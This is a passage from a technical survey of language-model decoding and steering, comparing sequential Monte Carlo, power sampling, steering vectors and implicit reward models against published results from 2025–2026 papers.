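| Majority vote of 32 answers | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| Marginal sharpening, $K = 32$ | 84.0 | 92.7 | 30.3 |

Power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on maths here, and its score is even lower (64.8%) in a second table in the paper. It also took 115 minutes per HumanEval+ problem, versus three for marginal sharpening. Power sampling repeatedly rewrites its output, which is slow with these models because they write long reasoning before they answer.

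### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial answers, called particles, at the same time, instead of rewriting one answer many times. The program draws each particle's next token from a convenient distribution, such as the tokenwise decoder's, then weights the particle to correct for the difference between that distribution and the target. When the weights become very uneven, the program draws a new set of particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, which duplicates some partial answers and drops others.

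If the target is the sequence-level distribution and the tokenwise decoder supplies the tokens, the correcting weight at each step is $Z_t$. In the two-token example, about 500 of 1,000 particles start with a and 500 with b. At the second step, the weight is 1.64 for particles that start with a and 1 for those that start with b. After resampling, about 820/1,320, or 62%, of the particles start with a, matching the target.

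Comparing low temperature with Power-SMC tests this correction fairly directly, because the two methods differ mainly in whether they account for the normalisers. In the table of seven-billion-parameter models above, Power-SMC scored 5 to 9 percentage points higher than low temperature on MATH500 and 5 to 16 points higher on HumanEval. On GPQA, the two methods scored about the same with both Qwen models, but Power-SMC scored 10 points lower with DeepSeek-Math.

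Constrained decoding provides another test that doesn't use a quality score. Dang and colleagues asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to turn 500 questions into database queries. Ordinary locally constrained decoding, which uses one particle, got 59.8% right. Accuracy rose to 65.4% with four particles and 67.2% with eight.

Some of the benefit of more careful methods comes from completing the answer within the token limit. A locally constrained decoder can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, and about 5% of its JSON function calls were invalid even with 16 particles. Dang and colleagues therefore also forbid any token that would leave too few tokens for a valid ending. This made every function call valid and raised query accuracy with eight particles to 69.0%, with about 10% more running time than unconstrained generation. Adding a simple statistical model of the likely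 continuations gave 69.1%, but in the function-calling tests this version ran three to ten times slower than unconstrained generation.

*Sampling for Quality* also uses a reward and reports much larger gains. Its method keeps 16 particles and scores each one after every block of text (512 tokens for maths, 64 for code). After resampling, it tries to rewrite low-scoring duplicates, and it evaluates each rewrite partly by looking ahead over two continuations.

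| Percentage correct | Qwen2.5, MATH500 | Qwen2.5, HumanEval | DeepSeek-Math, MATH500 | DeepSeek-Math, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and resampling only | 71.0 | 78.7 | 51.6 | 62.8 |
| With rewriting and lookahead | 79.0 | 87.8 | 60.4 | 78.1 |

The full method beat GRPO by 5 points on MATH500 with Qwen2.5 and by 11 with DeepSeek-Math, though with Qwen2.5-Math it was 0.3 points behind. (The paper's abstract gives 78.4% instead of 79.0% for Qwen2.5.)

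Little of this is evidence about normalisers. The resampling stage targets the low-temperature tokenwise distribution multiplied by the rewards, so its weights contain only rewards. The normalisers enter only when the program rewrites duplicates. On HumanEval, the reward also came from running unit tests, which is how the benchmark scores programs. Methods without that reward, including GRPO, had no such check on their outputs. The gain from rewriting and lookahead is more informative because both rows of the table use the same rewards, but it combines the effects of lookahead, extra attempts and a change of target.

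### Two checks in which the correction did little

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the identity directly. They trained copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using simple features of text, such as readability and variety of vocabulary, as rewards. Their decoder combines two, four or eight of these copies to imitate a model trained on a weighted mix of the same rewards. They drew 64 answers of up to 96 tokens from the decoder for each of 16 prompts. They weighted each answer by the product of its normalisers, which turns the sample into one from the sequence-level target.

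In the table, the effective share is the fraction of the 64 answers that effectively contribute after weighting. The reward change is in standard deviations. Distance is the KL divergence from the model trained with GRPO on the mixed reward, scaled so that the reference model's distance is 1.

| Copies combined | $\gamma$ | Effective share | Reward change | Distance, tokenwise | Distance, sequence-level |
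|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.53 | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.20 | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The two distributions clearly differ. In the last row, the weights are so uneven that 64 answers have an effective sample size of about seven. The distributions differ even at $\gamma = 1$, because a product of several models' probabilities doesn't generally sum to one. Yet the average reward hardly changed, and the sequence-level target was further from the trained model in all six settings, significantly in five.

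With so few effective answers, a small change in reward could go undetected, but probably not a large one. The distances are harder to interpret because GRPO rescales rewards during training and may stop well short of the optimum. A distribution can therefore be closer to the ideal tilt but further from what GRPO produced. The tokenwise decoder was the better tool here for predicting the result of training.

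Arzhantsev and colleagues checked the token-by-token step in marginal sharpening. On LiveCodeBench, with an eight-billion-parameter model and $K = 4$, they replaced the single answer with eight particles weighted by the normalisers. They resampled the particles 2.7 times per problem on average, so the weights did vary. Both versions produced usable code on 62 problems. The two programs were identical on 41 of these problems and differed only in variable names or imports on 15. The researchers read the other six pairs and judged the logic to be the same.

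### What could reconcile the findings

Let $w = \prod_t Z_t / Z$ be the weight that turns a tokenwise sample into a sequence-level one, and let $q$ be any measure of an answer's quality. The average of $w$ under the decoder is 1, so correcting the decoder changes average quality by exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{seq}}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{tok}}[q] = \text{Cov}_{\text{tok}}(w, q).$$

Normalisers can vary enormously without affecting quality, provided that good and bad answers get large and small weights equally often. The PoEM results seem to fit this pattern. PoEM's rewards measured features such as readability, which build up gradually over a text, and there is no obvious reason why more readable answers should have larger normalisers.

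In power sampling, a large product of normalisers means that the model was confident at most steps. If confident answers are more often correct, as is plausible for maths and code, restoring the normalisers should help. It should do nothing or cause harm where the model is confidently wrong, which might explain the results on GPQA. In constrained decoding, a small product means that the decoder forced the answer into the required format although the model gave the allowed tokens little probability. Such answers are probably worse on average.

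The timing of a correction could also matter. Correction is most useful when an early token commits the model to one of several very different answers, as in the five-digit example or the star graphs that value functions solved. In marginal sharpening, the program corrects only the final answer, after the reasoning is complete. By then the reasoning has apparently settled what the code will do, leaving only names and layout to choose.

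These explanations are untested because none of the studies measured the covariance. Measuring it would take little extra compute, since the decoder already calculates every $Z_t$. A developer could record the product of the $Z_t$ values for a few hundred rated answers and check whether better answers have larger products before running sixteen particles.

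## Whether a steering vector acts like a reward

All the decoders above add a number directly to each token's log-probability. Steering instead changes the model's activations, and the rest of the model converts that change into new logits. A steering vector therefore also raises or lowers every token's score, but its designer doesn't choose the amounts. How closely these changes in score resemble a reward depends largely on where in the model the vector is added.

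### How to make and apply a steering vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per position. Each layer adds a contribution to the list, and after the last layer an output matrix turns the list into logits.

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. For a warmer chatbot it would work like this:

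1. The developer collects two sets of texts, one warm and one curt.
2. A program runs the model on each text and records the activations at the last token, at one chosen layer.
3. It averages the activations within each set and subtracts the curt average from the warm one. The result is the steering vector $d$.
4. While the model writes, the program adds $m\,d$ to the activations at the same layer, where $m$ sets the strength.

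A negative $m$ should make the chatbot curter. Like Context Steering, this is reward-free control, but the program computes $d$ only once rather than a new contrast at every token. Developers find the layer by trial and error. Bigelow and colleagues tested every second layer and found that a single layer worked best in each model, such as layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) gives a condition under which subtracting averages is the right thing to do. Suppose that warm and curt activations both follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and that each has variance one in every direction and no correlations. Then

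$$\log \frac{p_+(h)}{p_-(h)} = (\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot h + \text{constant},$$

and the direction in which this log-ratio rises fastest is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which is the steering vector. Under this assumption, adding $d$ is the most direct way to make an activation look as if it came from warm text. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) similarly treats the vector as one step uphill on a score, and generalises the score so that the best direction depends on the current activation.

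However, these scores apply to activations rather than to the answers that a reward would score. To find the implied reward, we have to trace how the steering vector changes the logits.

### Just before the output matrix

The easy case is a vector added after the last layer. If $h$ is the final list of activations, $W$ the output matrix and $b$ a fixed offset, the logits are $Wh + b$. With steering they become

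$$W(h + m\,d) + b = (Wh + b) + m\,W d.$$

The second term doesn't contain $h$, so it is the same whatever the text so far. Writing $w_v$ for the row of $W$ that belongs to token $v$, the steered probabilities are

$$\pi(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{m\, w_v \cdot d}.$$

This is an exact tokenwise tilt in which every token has a fixed bonus. At $\beta = 1$, the implied reward of an answer is the sum of its tokens' bonuses, minus the log-normalisers from the previous section. The sum of bonuses ignores word order, and a bonus for "glad" adds the same amount to "I am not glad" as to "I am glad".

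The three tokens from the start, "Paris", "a" and "located", have logits 5, 3 and 2. Suppose their rows in a tiny output matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A steering vector of (0, 2), meant to promote "a", adds 0, 2 and 1 to their logits. The probability of "a" rises from 11.4% to 46.8%, but "located" also rises, from 4.2% to 6.3%, because its row partly overlaps with the vector. Such side effects are hard to avoid in a real model, because a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot set the bonuses of more than 100,000 tokens independently.

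Many models also rescale the activations just before the output matrix. A vector added before this rescaling produces a bonus that varies somewhat with the text, so the result holds only approximately.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector for the last layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, rewarding correct answers and leaving the model's weights unchanged. The vector, which acts as a fixed bonus, closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained. It did so mostly by making the model begin its answer with the word "To". Starting the answer with "To" without using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

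In a Llama model, the last-layer vector had a weaker effect and favoured "Step". With greedy decoding, writing "Step" at the start worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector kept adding its bonuses after the first token.

Training in this experiment rewarded correct mathematics, but the implied reward was largely a bonus for an opening word. The word helps because of how these models continue after it. A developer who saw only the token bonuses would be unlikely to guess what the vector was for.

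### At earlier layers

Most steering happens in the middle of the model, where later layers still have to process the change. Let $F(h)$ be the logits that the remaining layers produce from activations $h$. For a small step,

$$F(h + m\,d) \approx F(h) + m\,J(h)\,d,$$

where the matrix $J(h)$ holds the rate at which each logit changes with each activation. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses this kind of expansion to study how far a vector can move the output distribution.

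Because $J$ depends on $h$, the bonus for a token now depends on the text so far. A vector that steers toward warmth could favour "glad" after "I'm so" and do almost nothing after "The refund takes". For larger steps, the terms left out of the approximation also matter, so doubling $m$ may not double the bonuses. Doubling the strength of a steering vector may therefore produce a different reward, whereas doubling a whole answer's log-ratio only halves $\beta$.

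*Small Vectors, Big Effects* shows the context's influence growing with depth. The paper measures how closely the change at each token points in the average direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. One layer after the vector, the similarity was always at least 0.8. It fell as the change passed through more layers, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the end.

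This dependence on context also seems to be what makes steering effective. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found that fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers and poorly near the output. Steering is therefore weakest in the case where we can write down the reward exactly. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved the results at all four late layers they tested, but a control with the same number of trainable parameters and a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement.

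### Steering as a change in prior odds

Even if the effect on individual tokens is complicated, the effect on a whole trait may be simple. Bigelow and colleagues propose that a steering vector changes how probable a model considers a concept before it reads the prompt, while examples in the prompt act as evidence for that concept. By Bayes' rule the two should add in log-odds. With $N$ examples and strength $m$, their model is

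$$\log \frac{P(\text{trait})}{1 - P(\text{trait})} = b + a\,m + c\,N^{k},$$

where $b$ is the starting log-odds, $a$ is the effect of the vector, $c$ is the effect of the examples, and $k$ is below one because each further example adds less.

With invented values of $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $c = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the model gives the trait a probability of 1.8% without steering or examples. It takes 16 examples to raise this to 50%. At $m = 1$, the starting probability is 12%, and four examples are enough to reach 50%.

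The main tests used five sets of statements, each expressing an attitude the model normally rejects, such as moral nihilism. Each set had 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The researchers tested 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the trait-matching answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the four constants for each set and language model, and predicted the results at strengths they had left out of the fit.

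The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and about as high for a Qwen model, a Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The formula also predicted how many examples would bring the trait to 50%, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B. A high correlation is easier to get here than it might seem, because many of the probabilities lie on a long plateau near one and most of the strengths left out of the fit were between strengths included in it. Even so, the formula fits 725 averages well with four constants.

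For a yes-or-no question, adding $a\,m$ to the log-odds is the same as tilting the model at $\beta = 1$ with a reward that is $a\,m$ higher for the trait-matching answer. The results therefore fit a stable reward and a changed prior equally well. A fixed bonus for one word can't explain them. "Yes" matched the trait in half the questions and "No" in the other half, so a bonus for "Yes" would have helped on one half and hurt on the other.

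The simple formula holds only at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for most sets, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the nihilism sets. Much larger strengths push the answers towards 50%, regardless of the examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on the small model phi-4-mini. The correlation fell to 0.87 on traits the models already favour, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 in a test with three possible labels instead of yes or no, but none of the tests involved free text. The formula also describes averages better than individual answers.

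### Choosing a vector to raise a reward

Steering can also start from an explicit reward. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a separate vector at each position of the answer, just before the output matrix, and optimise these vectors separately for each prompt. They repeatedly sample a batch of answers, score them, and shift the vectors towards tokens from high-scoring answers. They use the standard KL-regularised objective.

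The exponential tilt is the best unrestricted solution, but these vectors generally can't produce it, because the tilt's exact bonus at each position depends on the earlier tokens. The vector at the tenth position, for example, is the same whatever the first nine tokens were. The method therefore searches for the distribution closest to the tilt among those that steering can produce.

Computing the full KL penalty is awkward, because changing an early token changes the text that later vectors act on. Entesari and colleagues use an approximation for small steps. If steering adds $\delta(v)$ to the logit of token $v$, then at that position

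$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta(v)].$$

Raising every logit equally has zero variance, so the approximation correctly gives zero divergence. In the "Paris" example, the approximation gives 0.21, while the true divergence is 0.41. At a tenth of the strength, the approximation gives 0.0021 and the true divergence is 0.0023, so the approximation is accurate for gentle steering but poor for strong steering.

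The tests compared this method with best-of-$N$ and with AISP, an earlier method that also searches for vectors just before the output matrix. All three generated the same number of answers per prompt, 256 or 1,024 depending on the model, and the table gives the average score of the best answer. The first four rows use a reward model's scores on everyday prompts. The last three give the percentage of unit tests passed on programming problems, and they show AISP at the better of two settings.

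| | Best-of-$N$ | AISP | Minimally invasive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion, everyday prompts | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, everyday prompts | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, everyday prompts | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion, everyday prompts | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| LFM2.5, programming | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3, programming | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
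| Llama 3, programming | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

Entesari and colleagues count this as the best result in six of seven settings, although the last row is a tie. On 100 of the everyday prompts with the smallest model, their method also diverged less from the original than steering without a penalty did (48 compared with 162) and earned slightly more reward. The same reward model guided the search and judged the everyday answers, so those gains may not reflect better answers. Each vector is also specific to one prompt, which makes the method more like a search procedure than a reusable reward.

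Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*, briefly fine-tune the model on labelled task data, usually for one pass. At each generation step, they take the log-ratio of the tuned model's next-token probabilities to the original's. They subtract the average log-ratio, weight each token by its probability under the tuned model, and add a multiple of the result to the tuned model's logits. They call the result a steering vector, but it acts on logits and changes at every step, so it works more like the contrastive decoders than like a vector $d$ in the activations.

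The paper describes the shift as moving further towards the task, but with a positive multiplier the printed formula moves back towards the original model. The program fits the multiplier to labelled examples and allows negative values, so the data may determine the direction. The proof that one such step is equivalent to a step of fine-tuning is also weaker than it appears, because it uses only the chain rule and would hold for any shift of the logits.

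The method mostly helped a little. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, it raised the average score of a tuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 44.5% to 47.8%, and gains on common-sense questions were mostly one or two points. The method relies on a plausibility cut-off like the one in contrastive decoding. Without it, the share of truthful answers in a free-text test fell from 55% to almost zero, and one answer consisted only of exclamation marks.

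### Training vectors by reinforcement learning

A steering vector can reasonably be called a compact form of a reward's effect if it can hold most of what a model learns from reward training. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with a reward for correct answers and compared the result with training all the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces the trainable numbers from eight billion to about 131,000. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and MATH consists of harder competition problems.

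| Percentage correct | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, unmodified | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K, vectors only | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K, all weights | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| MATH, unmodified | 1.5 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| MATH, vectors only | 51.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 |
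| MATH, all weights | 44.5 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 52.4 |

The table shows only models tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on. When tests on the other kind are included, the vectors matched or beat full training in 6 of 16 comparisons, with differences ranging from 6.9 points worse to 7.9 points better. Part of the improvement from near zero probably comes from better formatting, since answers earned credit only if they were inside a required box.

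The paper concludes that reinforcement learning strengthens skills the model already has. This conclusion assumes that a steering vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones, and the accuracy figures don't test that assumption. The experiments also covered few training settings.

Cai and colleagues trained vectors to imitate a model already trained with reinforcement learning. One vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks, which included science, code and following instructions. The vectors did much worse at imitating models that had been trained in other ways and differed more from the original. In image generation, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that vectors trained directly on a reward produced larger gains than ordinary reward training did in two models, one for drawing legible text and one for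 making pictures people prefer. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead proposes using a vector to guide weight training when all the sampled answers are wrong and the reward gives no direction.

A reward's effect doesn't correspond to one particular vector, though. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On science questions, the first set reached 67.5% and the eighth still reached 62.0%. However, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that at two single layers of its Qwen model, new vectors perpendicular to the original didn't match it. The implied reward depends more on the output distribution a vector produces than on the vector's direction, so two very different vectors could imply nearly the same reward, although equal accuracy doesn't prove that they do.

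Transfer between models was just as uneven. Vectors trained on the base version of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from the seven-billion-parameter maths model made the instruction-tuned model of the same size worse.

### How reliable steering is

Vectors made from averages, which need no reward, have a poorer record. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of making two Gemma models write about a given concept. Prompting worked better than every existing steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, weren't competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the finding about sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can beat simple baselines.

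A more serious problem with treating a steering vector as a reward is that the same vector can shift a model's behaviour in opposite directions on different prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Tan and colleagues found this in 2024 for a considerable share of prompts. Models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", explained part of it. How well steering worked depended mostly on the behaviour and was similar in two models. Steering had a weaker effect when extra instructions changed the prompt, and vectors generalised best to behaviour the model already showed without them.

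*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests vectors built from several types of prompt, with 250 training examples and 500 test examples per behaviour. All of them increased the desired behaviour on average, but between 29% and 43% of test examples moved the wrong way. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, the share was around half.

This is compatible with the smooth curves of Bigelow and colleagues, because they averaged over prompts. If a vector adds 2 to the log-odds on 65% of questions and subtracts 1 on the rest, the average shift is 0.95. That average can grow steadily with the strength even while the log-odds fall on about a third of the questions.

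A reward can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, but the constant doesn't change which of two answers to that prompt scores higher. So a vector that favours the warm answer on one question and the curt answer on another doesn't consistently reward warmth, and the reward its output implies isn't the one the developer had in mind when choosing the two sets of texts. An average effect is enough for someone who wants a chatbot to be warmer overall, but not for someone who wants to use the vector to judge individual answers.

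Developers can partly predict how unreliable a steering vector will be. The 2025 study of unreliability found that steering works better, and fails on fewer examples, when the activation differences for the individual training pairs point in similar directions. Developers can check this with little computation before using the vector, and the same check may also be useful for methods such as Activation Reward Models, which derive a score from the activations of a few examples. A direct test is to measure how often the vector raises the odds of the intended answer on new questions.

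## Whether implied rewards carry real information about quality

We can use the same kind of test to see how well an implied reward measures quality, by checking whether the better of two new answers to a prompt has the higher log-ratio. If log-ratios reflect how reward training changed existing models, we may also be able to use them to predict what training on a new reward would do.

### Implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

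In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models that differed only in how they computed the score. Both models in a pair started from the same language model and learned from the same preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit model computes $r = u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector of activations at the end of the answer and $u$ is a learned vector of weights. The implicit model uses DPO's log-ratio.

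They used six language models with one to eight billion parameters and ran each training three times. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs of chat answers and another on 1,000 pairs of answers to maths problems (the RewardMATH dataset). They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat test answers and translate them into French and Spanish, which changes the words but should preserve which answer is better. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that each kind of model ranked correctly; guessing would give 50%.

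| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
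| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Neither explicit nor implicit reward models were better on every test. After training on chat, the explicit models were about ten points better on new chat answers and on paraphrases, but the implicit models were much better on RewardBench's maths pairs. The implicit models were also better on code after either kind of training.

The strangest result is on RewardBench maths, where the implicit models ranked 73.7% of pairs correctly after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on maths. Razin and colleagues treat the two maths datasets as similar in content but different in wording, and argue that implicit models are especially sensitive to wording.

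### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

Their explanation comes from working out how one training step changes the score of a different answer. To keep this tractable, they assume that training leaves the activations alone and adjusts only the weights that turn activations into scores or logits. For the explicit model, a step on a preferred answer with activations $h^+$ and a rejected one with activations $h^-$ changes the score of another answer, with activations $\bar h$, by

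$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; \bar h \cdot (h^+ - h^-).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The score goes up if the new answer's activations are more like those of the preferred answer than those of the rejected one. The words affect the score only through the activations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

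When answers are a single token, the implicit model's logit for token $v$ is $w_v \cdot h$, where $w_v$ is the token's row in the output matrix, and a training pair changes only the rows of its own two tokens. If every training pair ranks "yes" above "no", the rows for "sure" and "never" don't change, so the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero and the model can rank them no better than chance. Razin and colleagues prove this for any test answers that don't appear in the training data. The explicit model can rank "sure" above "never" if its activations separate agreement from disagreement.

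With longer answers, the implicit reward can move the wrong way, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could fill the same place. Suppose a model follows "A truthful reply is" with "yes" or "certainly", and "My judgement:" with "no" or "nope", each with probability 0.5. Training raises "yes" to 0.8 and lowers "no" to 0.2, which leaves "certainly" at 0.2 and "nope" at 0.8. At $\beta = 1$, the last word contributes −0.92 to the reward for "certainly" and 0.47 for "nope", so the answer that disagrees gets the higher reward, even though the training pairs preferred agreement.

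A small experiment produced this reversal. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers all expressed agreement in one of four fixed phrasings. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original phrasings perfectly on new prompts. When the researchers substituted other phrasings with the same meanings, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit models scored 2%. This test exaggerates the problem, because each side had only four phrasings and the opening words alone identified the preferred answer. In the larger chat experiment, paraphrasing lowered the implicit models' scores by about seven points, roughly as much as it lowered the explicit models' scores. The implicit models' greater disadvantage was their lower score before paraphrasing, which Razin and colleagues attribute to the new chat answers being, in effect, rewordings of the training answers.

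This suggests that a log-ratio used in decoding may favour the particular words of the preferred training answers over equally good alternatives. Similarly, the steering vector improved maths mostly by promoting the word "To", although it came from reinforcement learning.

### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to check answers without learning to solve the problem. Some researchers had suggested that it must learn both, because raising the reward of a correct answer also raises its probability, and that this could hold the model back when a problem is much easier to check than to solve. But the increase in probability can be small. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts, the success rate needs to rise to at most 2.7 in a million for the implicit reward of every correct answer to exceed that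 of every wrong one by 1, at $\beta = 1$.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, implicit reward models based on a one-billion-parameter model distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit reward models. The same implicit models produced no valid routes when given one attempt per network.

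Two further experiments, both with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on chat, tested other explanations. An implicit reward depends on activations throughout the answer, while an explicit one uses only those at the end, so the first experiment trained an explicit model on the average of all the answer's activations. The second removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change altered the overall pattern.

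In another experiment, the researchers trained language models to say whether an answer was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. These models got 71.4% on new chat answers and an average of 66.6% on the reworded ones, close to the explicit models. A score based on a language model's output probabilities can therefore withstand rewording, and the difficulty arises when the score is the probability of the answer's own words.

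Razin and colleagues don't explain why the implicit models did better on code and on some maths. The version without a reference model, which scores an answer by its log-probability alone, showed the same advantage on unfamiliar subjects, so perhaps some of the ability to recognise good code and maths was already in the model before it saw any preferences.

### A reward in the pretrained model

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have found that any model trained on ordinary next-token prediction already contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward from observed behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal for that reward. Here, the behaviour is the human writing in the training data.

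Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, set out the steps. In reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety, the best policy chooses each token by a softmax over $Q(s,v)$, the value of continuing the text $s$ with token $v$. A language model also chooses tokens by a softmax, over its logits, so we can read the logits as these values. The value of the text as a whole is then

$$V(s) = \log \sum_v e^{Q(s,v)}.$$

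The reward for a token is whatever part of its value doesn't come from the text that follows, namely $Q(s,v) - V(s\,v)$. Because $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid s) = Q(s,v) - V(s)$, with $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the pretrained model, this equals

$$r(s,v) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid s) + V(s) - V(s\,v).$$

(Chen and colleagues also include a temperature and a discount on later rewards, both set to one here.)

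When we add up the rewards of an answer's tokens, the intermediate values cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the value after the end of the answer is zero, the sum equals the log-probability of the answer plus a constant for the prompt. The pretrained reward then ranks complete answers to a prompt only by how likely the model is to write them.

As with DPO's log-ratios, the probabilities don't determine the rewards of individual tokens. Adding the same number to every logit at one position raises $V$ there and moves reward between tokens, but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

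Chen and colleagues object that such a reward measures resemblance to the training text rather than sound reasoning, a problem they call mimetic bias. The same problem arises in the shoe shop, where the unmodified chatbot refuses curtly 60% of the time and offers store credit 10% of the time. The pretrained reward therefore ranks the replies in the reverse order of the shop's own rewards. An instruction such as "be generous" would change the probabilities and perhaps the ranking, but the information about quality would then come from the instruction.

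Power sampling, which rewards this same log-probability, had mixed results that fit the objection. Compared with low-temperature sampling, it raised scores on several maths and programming tests but lowered one model's scores on hard science questions.

The *LC-ERD* paper itself offers weaker evidence for mimetic bias. Chen and colleagues draw 64 solutions to each problem, keep those that pass a final check, and build a target distribution from them. They then add a correction to each token's reward based on how the model's distance from this target changes. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on difficult maths problems was 46.2% before training, 53.9% with EndoRM (an existing method that also takes its reward from the model), and 65.2% with their method.

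The reported score for logical consistency also rose from 48.1 to 91.2, compared with 62.4 for EndoRM. But this score measures agreement with the same kind of target that the method trains towards, so a high value is not independent evidence of better logic.

The correction is also limited because it is a difference between successive values, so it mostly cancels over a whole answer, just as $V$ did. For any fixed version of the model, answers that were likely under the pretrained model still receive the most reward. Removing the correction lowered accuracy to 58.4%, so the correction may make learning easier by giving feedback at every token. But the new information about correctness most plausibly comes from the check on the solutions.

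### Predicting what reward training would do

PoEM, a method by Hamidieh and colleagues, uses implied rewards to estimate what training a model on a new reward would produce, without doing that training. It starts with several models trained from one reference model on different rewards.

The simplest case is a new reward that is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights $\alpha_k$. If each existing model $\pi_k$ reached its optimum with the same $\beta$, the optimum for the new reward is

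$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha_k}.$$

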